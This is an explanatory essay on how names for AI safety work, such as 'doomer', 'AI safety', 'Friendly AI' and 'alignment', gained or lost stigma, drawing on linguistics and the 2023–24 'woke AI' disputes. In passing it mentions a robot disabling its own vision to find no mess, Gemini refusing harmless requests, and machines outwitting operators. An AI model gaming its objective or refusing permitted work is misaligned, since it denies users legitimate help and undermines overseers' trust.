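# How labels for AI safety and AI risk gain and lose stigma

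## How a label gains or loses a bad sense

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, though people disagree about how much harm the term covers and what kind. The people who do this work are called "AI safety researchers", "alignment researchers", "effective altruists" and "doomers", among other names. They chose some of these names and got others from their critics, and several have risen or fallen in standing within a few years. Linguists and philosophers of language have studied the same kind of change in words for disability, mental illness, race and sexuality, and most of their vocabulary applies to the AI cases with some adjustments.

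### The three camps

The names come from a quarrel. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sorts the parties into three camps.

In Häggström's usage, people in AI safety concentrate on what happens once AI systems become capable enough to compete with humanity for control. They worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. People in AI ethics work on more immediate harms, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost privacy and the energy that AI systems consume. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most restraints. They fear that caution and regulation will delay or prevent the benefits. Häggström counts the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them.

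Newcomers easily confuse these camps. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in 2022 that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The ethicists mainly complain that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. Häggström expected to find safety people making the reverse complaint, but found very little of it.

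Any two of the three camps (AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism) can side against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together that existential risk from AI is not real, against the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström would rather see ethics and safety united against the accelerationists. Émile Torres, a critic from the ethics side, treats safety and accelerationism as a single opponent.

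### What a label describes and what it adds

A computer scientist might test AI models for dangerous behaviour and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at ten per cent. With no change in her opinions, she could be an "AI safety researcher" on her employer's website, an "AI pessimist" in a newspaper profile and a "doomer" to an accelerationist on social media.

Labels change most in their valence, the good or bad feeling a word carries beyond its literal meaning. "AI safety researcher" is mildly flattering, since nearly everyone likes safety and "researcher" carries some of the prestige of science. "AI pessimist" suggests a gloomy temperament, which encourages readers to treat the person's estimate of the risk as a mood, and "doomer" adds ridicule.

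The labels also differ in what they describe. The first describes her job without implying a forecast. The other two describe a forecast, arguably inaccurately, since she thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. She might therefore object to "doomer" because it is contemptuous or because it is inaccurate, and the two complaints need different answers.

Researchers can measure a label's valence, meaning how positive or negative it is, from the words used around it. In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) used 13,915 English words that American raters had scored from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). For each year, they averaged the scores of the words that appeared within five words of a target phrase. In general American English, the words around "mental illness" grew more positive between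 1990 and 2016, but in psychology abstracts they grew more negative from 1970 on. A label can apparently lose stigma in one community while gaining it in another. The method is crude because it scores only the surrounding words, and about half of those in the general texts had no rating.

### How stigma gets attached

In pejoration, a neutral or favourable word becomes a term of contempt. "Knave", for example, once meant a boy servant and came to mean a dishonest man. "Knight" once had roughly the same meaning as "knave" but gained a favourable sense, a change that linguists call amelioration.

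Hostile use is the most direct cause. Pinker (1994), in *The Game of the Name*, points out that people learn a word by witnessing other people use it. Someone who has only heard a name from people mocking it will learn the mockery along with the meaning, whatever the thing named is like. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation*, argues that a speaker who uses a slur assigns a low role to the target and a high one to themselves. The low role then tends to carry over from the conversation into the target's social standing. This only works if the roles are already plausible enough. She mainly discusses slurs against oppressed groups, and "doomer" has no comparable history, but an exchange that casts one party as the sensible adult and the other as the crank has much the same structure.

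A technical term can gain a bad sense even when nobody is attacking the people who use it. Burridge's *Euphemism and Language Change* describes how this happened to the word "euphemism". Linguists use it for any inoffensive substitute, but much of the public, influenced by Orwell, now takes it to mean language that governments use to hide killing.

Concept creep, the widening of a concept to cover milder cases and new kinds of case, damages a label less directly. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) described it in psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, trauma and prejudice. Bullying is the clearest example, and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) traces how its meaning widened. In the 1970s the word referred to intentional, repeated aggression among children, directed at someone weaker. It then spread "horizontally" to new kinds of case, such as bullying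 among adults at work, shunning and online harassment. It also spread "vertically" to less extreme cases, such as acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

Widening does not in itself give a word stigma. Baes and colleagues treat a word's breadth and intensity as separate dimensions from its sentiment, and a word could widen for decades while people went on feeling the same about it. But widening makes stigma possible, because a listener who finds the newest and mildest cases silly can apply that judgment to the whole word. People who care about the original, severe cases then have to add adjectives to distinguish them. Baes and colleagues suggest this need as a possible reason why "severe" and "serious" appeared more often with "mental illness" in psychology abstracts from the 1990s.

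Concept creep can also make a word sound political. Haslam argued that the trend partly reflects a liberal moral agenda, and later studies found that people with broad concepts of harm tend to be liberals. A word for harm that keeps widening in meaning may therefore start to sound left-wing, even if its first users were not. Concept creep can also affect words for preventing harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has crept in both directions.

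A label can also gain stigma by association with people or ideas that already have a bad name. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru connect all seven to eugenics and racism. Many safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, or from longtermism, its offshoot concerned with the far future. Torres concludes that even safety people who want to slow AI down are accelerationists at heart, who will join the race as soon as they think the technical problems are solved.

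Häggström calls this "grievance archaeology", and intellectual ancestry is weak evidence of what someone believes now. But he grants that Torres has some better evidence, about present conduct. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, then kept racing to develop it.

Finally, a label can gain a bad sense when people fit an unfamiliar position into a political stereotype they already know. Both ethicists and accelerationists do this to AI safety people, who mostly want to be on good terms with everyone. Ethicists mistake them for accelerationists, perhaps because both groups talk about enormously powerful future machines, while accelerationists group them with ethicists, perhaps because safety people also want rules.

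Fear of a stereotype can limit what people recommend even before anyone applies it to them. According to Häggström, until about 2022 people working on AI safety hardly ever proposed slowing AI down because they were afraid of looking like Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

### Reclaiming a label

Reclamation happens when the people targeted by a hostile label adopt it themselves, so that it loses its power to hurt. "Queer" is the standard example of success. According to Popa-Wyatt, individuals had used the word of themselves for decades, not always kindly. Then, in 1990, activists at New York's Pride march handed out a flyer urging everyone to use it, and the group Queer Nation made it into a chant. She follows a three-level model in which individuals first use the label, then the group uses it together as a rallying point, and finally outsiders accept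 the new, positive sense.

Members of a group must be the ones to start reclaiming a label, because a friendly outsider who uses the word too easily sounds like someone using it as an insult. They must also act together, and they need some power beforehand, which is why the public campaign for "queer" came only after gay people had won some acceptance. Experiments support the link between self-labelling and perceived power, but not for groups that seem too weak or where the contempt in the label seems deserved.

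Popa-Wyatt models the incentives as a game. If a hostile speaker uses the label and the target stays silent, the speaker gains a point of standing and the target loses one. If the target uses it proudly and nobody attacks, the target gains a point and the speaker loses one. If both use it, either the two moves cancel out or the target wins the point. If neither does, nothing changes. Under these assumed payoffs, the target does better by self-labelling whatever the speaker does, but Popa-Wyatt thinks a lone member of the group would not have the power to bring those payoffs about.

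Some members of target groups reject reclamation altogether. Popa-Wyatt borrows the term "absolutists" for those who think a slur will always express contempt and should disappear. Philosophers also disagree about whether reclamation changes the word's meaning; Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025), in *A metapragmatic stereotype-based account of reclamation*, discuss theories on which it does. In practice, the old use survives alongside the new one for a long time, and opponents can still use the word with contempt.

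A group may not need to be oppressed to reclaim a label. Popa-Wyatt mentions supporters of Donald Trump who felt insulted by the word "deplorables" and took it up. Their case is probably the closer precedent for AI labels. Taking up a label may also mislead people, a drawback that her game leaves out. If the researcher with the ten per cent estimate calls herself a doomer, listeners may think that she expects doom, whereas a gay man who calls himself queer concedes nothing false about himself.

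### Replacing it, and the treadmill

The alternative is to replace a damaged label with a new one. The standing objection is that the new label will pick up the old one's stigma. People coin a polite word for something they find distasteful, the distaste attaches to the new word, and they have to coin another. Pinker named this pattern the euphemism treadmill and explained it by saying that "concepts, not words, are in charge". Sharon Henderson Taylor had written of a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, according to Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* entry.

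Words for disability have often gained a bad sense over time. *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (Cambridge University Press, 2020) recounts how "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" went from medical categories to insults. "Crippled" began as a sympathetic term, then gave way to "handicapped", then to "disabled", and for some people to "differently abled". In an essay quoted in languagehat's *McWhorter on The Euphemism Treadmill*, the linguist John McWhorter says he thinks this process is inevitable but healthy, as long as people accept that terms need replacing about once a generation. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Curated language*, he predicts that in a generation "person living with a mental health condition" will sound just as bad as "mentally ill" does today.

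On this view, a replacement label lasts only if attitudes to the thing it names improve. Serano (2014) reached the same conclusion about transgender terminology before she had heard of Pinker's phrase. She argues that the terms will keep changing until trans people are no longer stigmatised.

Some replacements are still useful. One of languagehat's commenters compared a new term to an air-conditioned room, which is a relief to sit in even though it does nothing about global warming. Another noted that the treadmill works unevenly, since "bathroom", "restroom" and "men's room" coexist without much trouble. A new name can also change the description, which is a different aim from finding a softer term. Burridge notes that Black Americans who campaigned for "African American" wanted to draw attention to their historical roots, in line with "Italian American".

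The treadmill argument assumes that a label's stigma comes from the thing it names. If people recoil from the claim that AI could kill everyone, any name for that claim will eventually gain a bad sense. But if the stigma comes from a faction or scandal associated with the old name, a new name might avoid it, at least until opponents tie the new name to the same faction. The source of the stigma has to be determined separately for each label.

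### When a hostile label has a point

Stigma alone does not show that a label is wrong. "Nazi" carries enormous contempt, and it is accurate when applied to an actual Nazi. A hostile label can be a fair description or contain a criticism that deserves an answer, and the people it targets have an obvious motive to complain about the tone and ignore the content.

The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The phrase is scornful, but it also amounts to a claim that the danger is not real. People who make this claim usually add that talking about the danger takes attention away from more pressing problems. Häggström cites two early tests of this second claim. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, when extinction warnings were widely reported. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read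 about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics. He considers neither conclusive, but both are evidence against it. The first claim is much harder to settle. Häggström argues at length that it is wrong, but accepts that if Whittaker were right, there would be a strong case for spending money on other problems instead.

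## "AI safety": how a technical name became a partisan word

Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the ten years before 2024, "AI safety" was an informal term among a small group of people who feared that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. They imagined a machine that would destroy civilisation in pursuit of its own aim, such as making as many paper clips as possible. By the middle of 2024, the term could suggest political censorship to an American conservative.

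Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the term a more ordinary meaning. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. Their running example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. They thought engineers could study such problems without discussing superintelligent machines, which they felt could encourage needless speculation. They supported work on fairness, privacy and security but treated it as separate from accidents. In 2016, then, "AI safety" covered both robot accidents and the end of the world, but not bias in a bank's loan software.

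These definitions did not fit real products perfectly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real-world cases and focused on what the definitions left out.

### From accidents to offensive language

Engineers who built chatbots used "safety" in another sense. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), "safe" mostly means inoffensive. A model that learns to talk from human conversations also learns people's insults and prejudices, and the paper offers ways to get rid of them. In one method, people try to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and the conversations become training data for a classifier, a program that labels replies as safe or unsafe. Engineers can use the classifier to screen the chatbot's replies, or to put safe responses into the training data where needed so that the chatbot no longer depends on a separate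 filter. One drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that a chatbot could avoid all offence by always replying that it did not know how to respond.

In a July 2022 update on bias and safety, OpenAI said its image generator, DALL·E 2, would now draw a more varied set of people when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as "firefighter" does. In OpenAI's own tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The same update described better content filters and measures against fake pictures of public figures.

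ChatGPT's release later that year brought these controls to a mass audience. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* explained in June 2024 that retraining the underlying models would have taken many months and a lot of money. Companies instead added "guardrails", which reduced but did not eliminate bias, falsehoods and hate speech in the output.

Governments and companies also began to put very different problems under one heading. The US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Google moved 90 per cent of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team.

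### Creep along two axes

Fearnley and Habli describe this widening as concept creep and compare it with how safety science, the discipline behind the technical standards for cars and industrial electronics, uses the term. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. Engineers do not expect to eliminate risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable for each use.

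Horizontal creep added new kinds of harm. If a hiring program rejects qualified women because it learned from biased records, nobody is injured and nothing breaks, so traditional safety engineers would have considered this peripheral at most. The British government's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. Vertical creep lowered the threshold for harms that engineers already recognised. Harm to health used to mean injury, death or severe psychological damage such as trauma. Researchers now also test whether a chatbot makes its users anxious or emotionally dependent.

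Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. Unlike a nuclear plant, which follows fixed procedures, a chatbot can hold personal conversations with millions of people. They think the wider meaning is useful because developers can no longer assume that "safe" means "causes no injuries" and have to specify which harms they have dealt with. They also see a risk that the word will become too broad to use. After the international AI summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

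Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as horizontal creep too. This makes sense to an engineer, since humanity losing control of its future goes well beyond burns and broken equipment. But it is misleading as a history of the phrase "AI safety", because people worried about extinction were among the first to use it. Fearnley and Habli mostly compare what engineers and AI researchers mean by "safety", and they support the comparison with quotations rather than year-by-year counts of usage. Much of the later quarrel over the term depends on which group's meaning one starts from. Someone who starts from safety engineering will see both bias and extinction as late additions, while someone who starts from the early AI safety community will see only bias that way.

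### How "safety" came to suggest censorship

Social media companies use the name "trust and safety" for the work of deciding which posts and accounts to remove. Many conservatives already saw that work as censorship of their views, and some carried the suspicion over to AI.

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of a16z, his investment firm. He wrote that he had seen the "trust and safety" wars up close, and that the same demands to suppress hate speech and misinformation were now moving to AI. He argued that any system for restricting terrible content soon attracts officials and activists who want to restrict much more. Fortune (2023) opened its report with his warning about the "thought police".

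Yet Andreessen aimed this charge at "AI alignment". He wrote that "AI safety" was the older term, used by people who worried that AI would literally kill everyone, and that they were annoyed that the subject had changed. Alignment researchers would dispute his account of their field, but it helps to date the shift, because it shows that in mid-2023 even a hostile critic could still use "AI safety" to mean fears of extinction.

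Four months later, Andreessen separated the two less carefully. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduced his list of names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology. The list included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

The best-known example of supposedly "woke" AI came in February 2024. Google had just added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and users found that it drew America's founding fathers as Black. Google stopped the tool from making pictures of people on 22 February. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk were by then calling the company "woke". Eastern Mirror (2024) quoted Musk accusing Google's models of running on "racist, anti-civilisational programming". Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*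 said the tool had often downplayed or ignored white people.

The next day, Google published an explanation by one of its executives, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, reasoning that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But it had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that no AI was perfect but that people rightly held Google to a high standard (Allyn, 2024).

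OpenAI had adjusted DALL·E 2 in much the same way. OpenAI said the adjustment applied whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. "A founding father of the United States" doesn't explicitly specify a race, so a rule like this needs exceptions for historical prompts, and Google evidently had too few.

The episode damaged Google's reputation, and it also affected the term "AI safety" because, as Albergotti noted two weeks later, the industry had come to treat the ethnic mix of generated pictures as part of AI safety. That week, a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what the term should include. One attendee told him of a worry that the term lumped political subjects such as content moderation together with bioweapons. Albergotti wrote that "AI safety" was in danger of becoming a synonym for "woke AI".

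Musk responded by giving the term a new meaning. Axios reported in June 2024 that he was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing guardrails against racist, antisemitic and otherwise offensive speech. In a talk that May, he said AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect. Axios pointed out that someone who thinks censorship is more dangerous than hate speech can sincerely call this safety. But Musk has also limited the speech of X users who criticised him.

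Musk still used "safety" as a term of praise, but Andreessen's side treated it as a cover for censorship. In December 2024 Andreessen called AI "a censorship machine from Day One", and MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign site, reported his complaint that censors hid behind names like "trust and safety".

### What the critics got right

The conservative criticism had a factual basis. Bias was an early target of safety work on language models. Years before Gemini, researchers built filters for offensive language and called them safety classifiers. OpenAI presented a change to the mix of people in its pictures alongside its other safety measures. Raghavan admitted that Google's tool had produced inaccurate pictures and refused reasonable requests.

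They were wrong to treat the whole field as a project of this kind. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper on accidents, had set fairness aside as a separate subject, and many of the people most afraid of extinction wanted nothing to do with the bias work. Andreessen also said that the censorship was "100% intentional". Google did mean to vary the people in its pictures, but by its own account it did not mean to put Black men at the founding of the United States. The company had an obvious motive for saying so, but its explanation is more plausible than the claim that it produced those images on purpose.

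The two kinds of work overlap technically. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Companies can use similar methods to suppress both. A company could loosen its controls on offensive speech and keep those on bomb-making instructions, and most critics of "woke AI" would presumably want that. But a campaign against "guardrails" in general does not distinguish between the two.

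### Should one word cover every harm?

Some people in AI blamed the term's political trouble on its breadth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI issue fair loans were different problems that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on existential risk, preferred to name the specific concern, such as deepfakes. Albergotti compared AI safety to workplace safety. He thought the US agency that protects workers from physical harm would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He concluded that using a single term for different AI concerns exposed work on nuclear and biological dangers to "toxic political discourse".

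Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the critics had the history backwards. She said academics and companies' trust and safety teams had studied the safety of algorithms first and had always defined it broadly. In her view, the British institute had tried to narrow the term in 2023 to technical problems with future systems. She added that many of the supposedly extra harms, such as fraud against older people and damage to young people's mental health, worried both parties.

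Nelson's history fits the chatbot engineers of 2020 but not Amodei and colleagues, who explicitly left fairness out. Her point about the two parties is stronger. By early 2024, "AI safety" covered dozens of harms, but the outrage was about a few of them, especially the depiction of race in images and limits on speech. A term can be broad without being partisan if none of the issues it covers is already politically contested.

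More precise names would have helped with some of this. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, readily told Albergotti that existential risk was a different matter from how many Muslim women appear in pictures of car mechanics. But a narrower name would not have won over Andreessen, who had put the term "existential risk" itself on his list and opposed it knowing what it meant. Researchers have still tried several substitutes for "AI safety."

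Yudkowsky also guessed that bias researchers, who mostly scorned the idea of extinction, were broadening every term for work on preventing it in order to put an end to that work. A more mundane explanation is that chatbot engineers needed a word for output that would not embarrass or hurt anyone, and "safe" was available.

### An engineering term with the engineering removed

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and argue that AI companies and groups worried about existential risk took an established engineering term and emptied it of its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

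They hold up Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis, as a model of proper practice. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and let the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life. Engineers still set numerical limits, and under one common scale for safety equipment, a system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies, by contrast, promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how small the chance must be.

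Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Traditionally, the acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set that level. This lets a company choose the standard and then judge its own compliance.

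The deepest disagreement is over alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that intentions are part of a system's requirements, and that meeting them does not make the system safe. A chemical plant can make the product its owners want and still poison the river. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further, arguing that companies' frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing dangerous capabilities, are about security. They enforce limits set by the developer, whereas safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate. The paper grants that such limits can still reduce danger, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous tools.

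Khlaaf and Myers West also blame this redefinition for some of the word's political decline. US Vice President J.D. Vance said that building things, from "reliable power plants" to chip factories, would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable, and that Vance could mock the word because AI researchers had so thoroughly detached it from that tradition.

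The retort is good, but it is weak evidence about cause. A politician who wants fewer rules has reason to mock "safety" whatever engineers mean by it. The claim that AI safety proponents use existential risk to speed up military adoption also fits companies that sell to armed forces much better than it fits campaigners who want to slow AI down.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that conventional safety engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous AI that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of other valves, but they have no such record for a machine that outwits its operators. This explains why AI researchers went beyond the older methods. It does not answer the complaint about thresholds, because without an agreed limit the company decides for itself how much risk counts as "safe".

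### The case for a broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad meaning is correct. On their definition, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a racist output or human extinction. Even this definition excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and work on using AI to help people flourish, because neither is mainly about preventing harm.

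They set two tests for a definition: it should explain why the field's accepted work belongs together, and using it should help reduce harm. A definition limited to future catastrophes fails the first test because most technical safety research involves experiments on existing models. Research on how a model responds to hostile inputs, for example, may protect people from a biased chatbot or from a bioweapon.

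For the second test, they compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent. Another considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The last two will sometimes reject a project that would prevent a lot of harm, so the first should prevent more harm overall. They add that a definition limited to catastrophe would let companies say they care about safety while resisting rules on the products they sell today.

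The natural worry is that extinction would get less attention if AI safety also included work on biased loans. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not prevent the most harm, while Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, would expect that it would. Where the money should go depends on who is right about the danger, which the definition cannot settle.

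Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison also assumes that people judge projects on their merits, whereas Albergotti feared that people would judge them by the label. An official who associates "AI safety" with AI-generated images of Black founding fathers may reject a project on bioweapons risk without reading the proposal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not answer this objection.

Others want to unite the fields more gradually. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues for joining them but acknowledges their different origins. Safety grew out of philosophical work on existential risk and drew heavily on effective altruism. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, accepts that the meaning of "safety" varies with context and recommends separate limits on acceptable risk for each sector. That would restore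 some of the precision that Khlaaf and Myers West think the word has lost, without restricting it to physical harm.

### "Responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, would rather drop the term "AI safety". He explained why in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, a letter he wrote in February 2025, the week of an international AI summit in Paris. US Vice President JD Vance had just told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Ng welcomed that emphasis but still wanted to stop harmful uses such as deepfake pornography, and he proposed calling that work "responsible AI".

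Ng argues that the term "AI safety" implies the technology itself is dangerous, when the danger lies in how people apply it. Nobody talks about "laptop safety", he says, because a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe until someone does something with it. He accepts that some products are different, since a badly built aeroplane is unsafe even with an attentive and skilled pilot.

The argument depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane. Ng treats it as a laptop because it is a general-purpose technology, but the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described are more like aeroplane faults. The cleaning robot knocks over the vase while its owner is using it as intended. Gemini's pictures were a mild case of the same problem, since people could ask an innocent question about American history and get a false answer because of how Google had tuned the system. The term "responsible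 AI" suits deliberate misuse better than faults like these.

The new name would also have a different political slant. Ng thought the 2023 summit had wasted time on "science-fiction" fears, and he hoped the new wording would speed AI up. People worried about extinction would have good reason to see the change as a way to drop their subject. The word "responsible" also has old associations, since Andreessen's 2023 list of enemies included "social responsibility" as well as "trust and safety".

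## Names researchers tried instead: "friendly AI", "alignment" and "notkilleveryoneism"

Ng wanted to drop "AI safety" because it made the technology sound dangerous. Most other substitutes came from people who thought AI was dangerous and wanted a name that described the danger better, or one they could say to a government minister without embarrassment.

### "Friendly AI"

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" in the early days of the research group he founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term to mean an AI that is benevolent by design. There was no established name to replace, and the competing picture of advanced AI came from films. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for the public, contrasts a Friendly AI, whose actions benefit humanity on the whole, with the hostile machines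 of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

The capital F in "Friendly AI" marks a technical term. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a technical website, explains that such an AI need not be personable or fun. According to Burden and colleagues (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Yudkowsky later proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. But many people took "friendly" in its everyday sense and assumed he meant a machine that would be their friend.

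By 2014 MIRI was looking for a replacement for "friendly AI". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, worried in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014) that the name suggested C-3PO, the fussy robot from *Star Wars*, and sounded whimsical for a serious research programme. He considered other names for work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks people can. "High-assurance AGI" borrowed a term for software such as autopilots, but he thought nobody would believe guarantees that strong for a machine smarter than its makers. "AGI control" might lead people to accuse him of wanting to enslave sentient robots. To him, "ethical AGI" sounded like philosophy, and "beneficial AGI" sounded like the work of cranks who wrote a lot of words and no mathematics. Of these names, he disliked "AGI safety" least.

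One commenter, who discussed AI risk with parts of the British government, called "friendly AI" an albatross because he could never use the term in those meetings without undermining his own argument.

Yudkowsky disliked "safe AI" even more, calling "safe" a technophobe's codeword. He wrote that people who loved technology had watched campaigners demand ever more safety from nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and would expect the same tactic with AI. He defended "Friendly AI" by saying that it did not sound like anything in particular, and suggested Greek or Latin roots for a replacement. One reader offered "Certus-AI", from the Latin for "dependable", and another pointed out that it was uncomfortably close to "certifiable".

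Muehlhauser replied that nobody objects to the term "computer security", which means reasonable rather than perfect protection. He also thought MIRI needed brilliant researchers more than it needed to please technology enthusiasts.

Yudkowsky was right that some enthusiasts would come to associate the word "safety" with their opponents, although he expected them to complain about exaggerated risks, and much of the later complaint was about censorship. Muehlhauser was right about officials. The British and American governments both later founded AI safety institutes, and it is hard to imagine either using "Friendly AI" in the name.

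The name "friendly AI" still has occasional supporters. A commenter on *Alignment and Safety, part one* argues that an ant should care only whether a vastly superior intelligence is friendly to ants, not whether it is "aligned" with the ant's goals.

### "AI accidents"

In about 2017, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised a different phrase, "AI risk". Taken literally, the phrase covers every danger from AI, including deliberate misuse and mass unemployment, but MIRI and similar organisations often used it to mean only a catastrophe caused by a badly designed machine. Sceptics who dismissed that possibility then seemed to dismiss "AI risk" altogether, even if they worried about smaller failures. The phrase also made newcomers think of science fiction.

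The post recommended "AI accidents", using the definition from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The word "accident" conveys that a machine can do harm without malice. It also covers familiar and unfamiliar failures of every size, from a racist court algorithm, to a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner, to a machine that destroys the world to make paper clips. The post predicted that the term would help in government offices, where a junior official might not dare to bring up superintelligence. If the subject was accidents of every size, anyone who wanted to exclude the biggest ones would have to argue for doing so.

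One reader wanted to try the new phrase after getting funny looks for mentioning AI risks. Another replied that it would avoid the funny looks only by confusing the issue, because people would agree that accidents are bad and then find that they had apparently endorsed a particular theory about superintelligence. A third pointed out that most of robotics is stopping robots from crashing into things, so roboticists could claim any money set aside for accident prevention. Chemists had claimed nanotechnology money in much the same way when that term was fashionable.

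The most serious objection to "accident" was that it misdescribed the risk. An accident is a departure from how a system normally behaves, but Yudkowsky and others feared a system that would do exactly what its designers specified, with terrible results. The word also leaves out misuse. It therefore works better as a name for one category of risk than for the whole subject, and some organisations have used it that way.

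Someone asked whether "AI accidents" would acquire the stigma of "AI risk" through the euphemism treadmill. The post's author thought this was possible but worth risking. The field never adopted the name, so nobody found out.

### "Alignment"

Another name, "alignment", was already spreading. In 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI", and neither liked "the control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. People at MIRI remember Russell suggesting "alignment", though he has reportedly denied coining it. MIRI's draft research plan still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November.

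A passage from Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the reasons for the change. A commenter reproduced it under *A note on terminology*. "Control" sounds adversarial, as if the AI were a rocket already pointed in a bad direction and someone had to wrestle with it. "Safety" suggests an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. In the same way, pointing an AI at the right goal should be part of building it.

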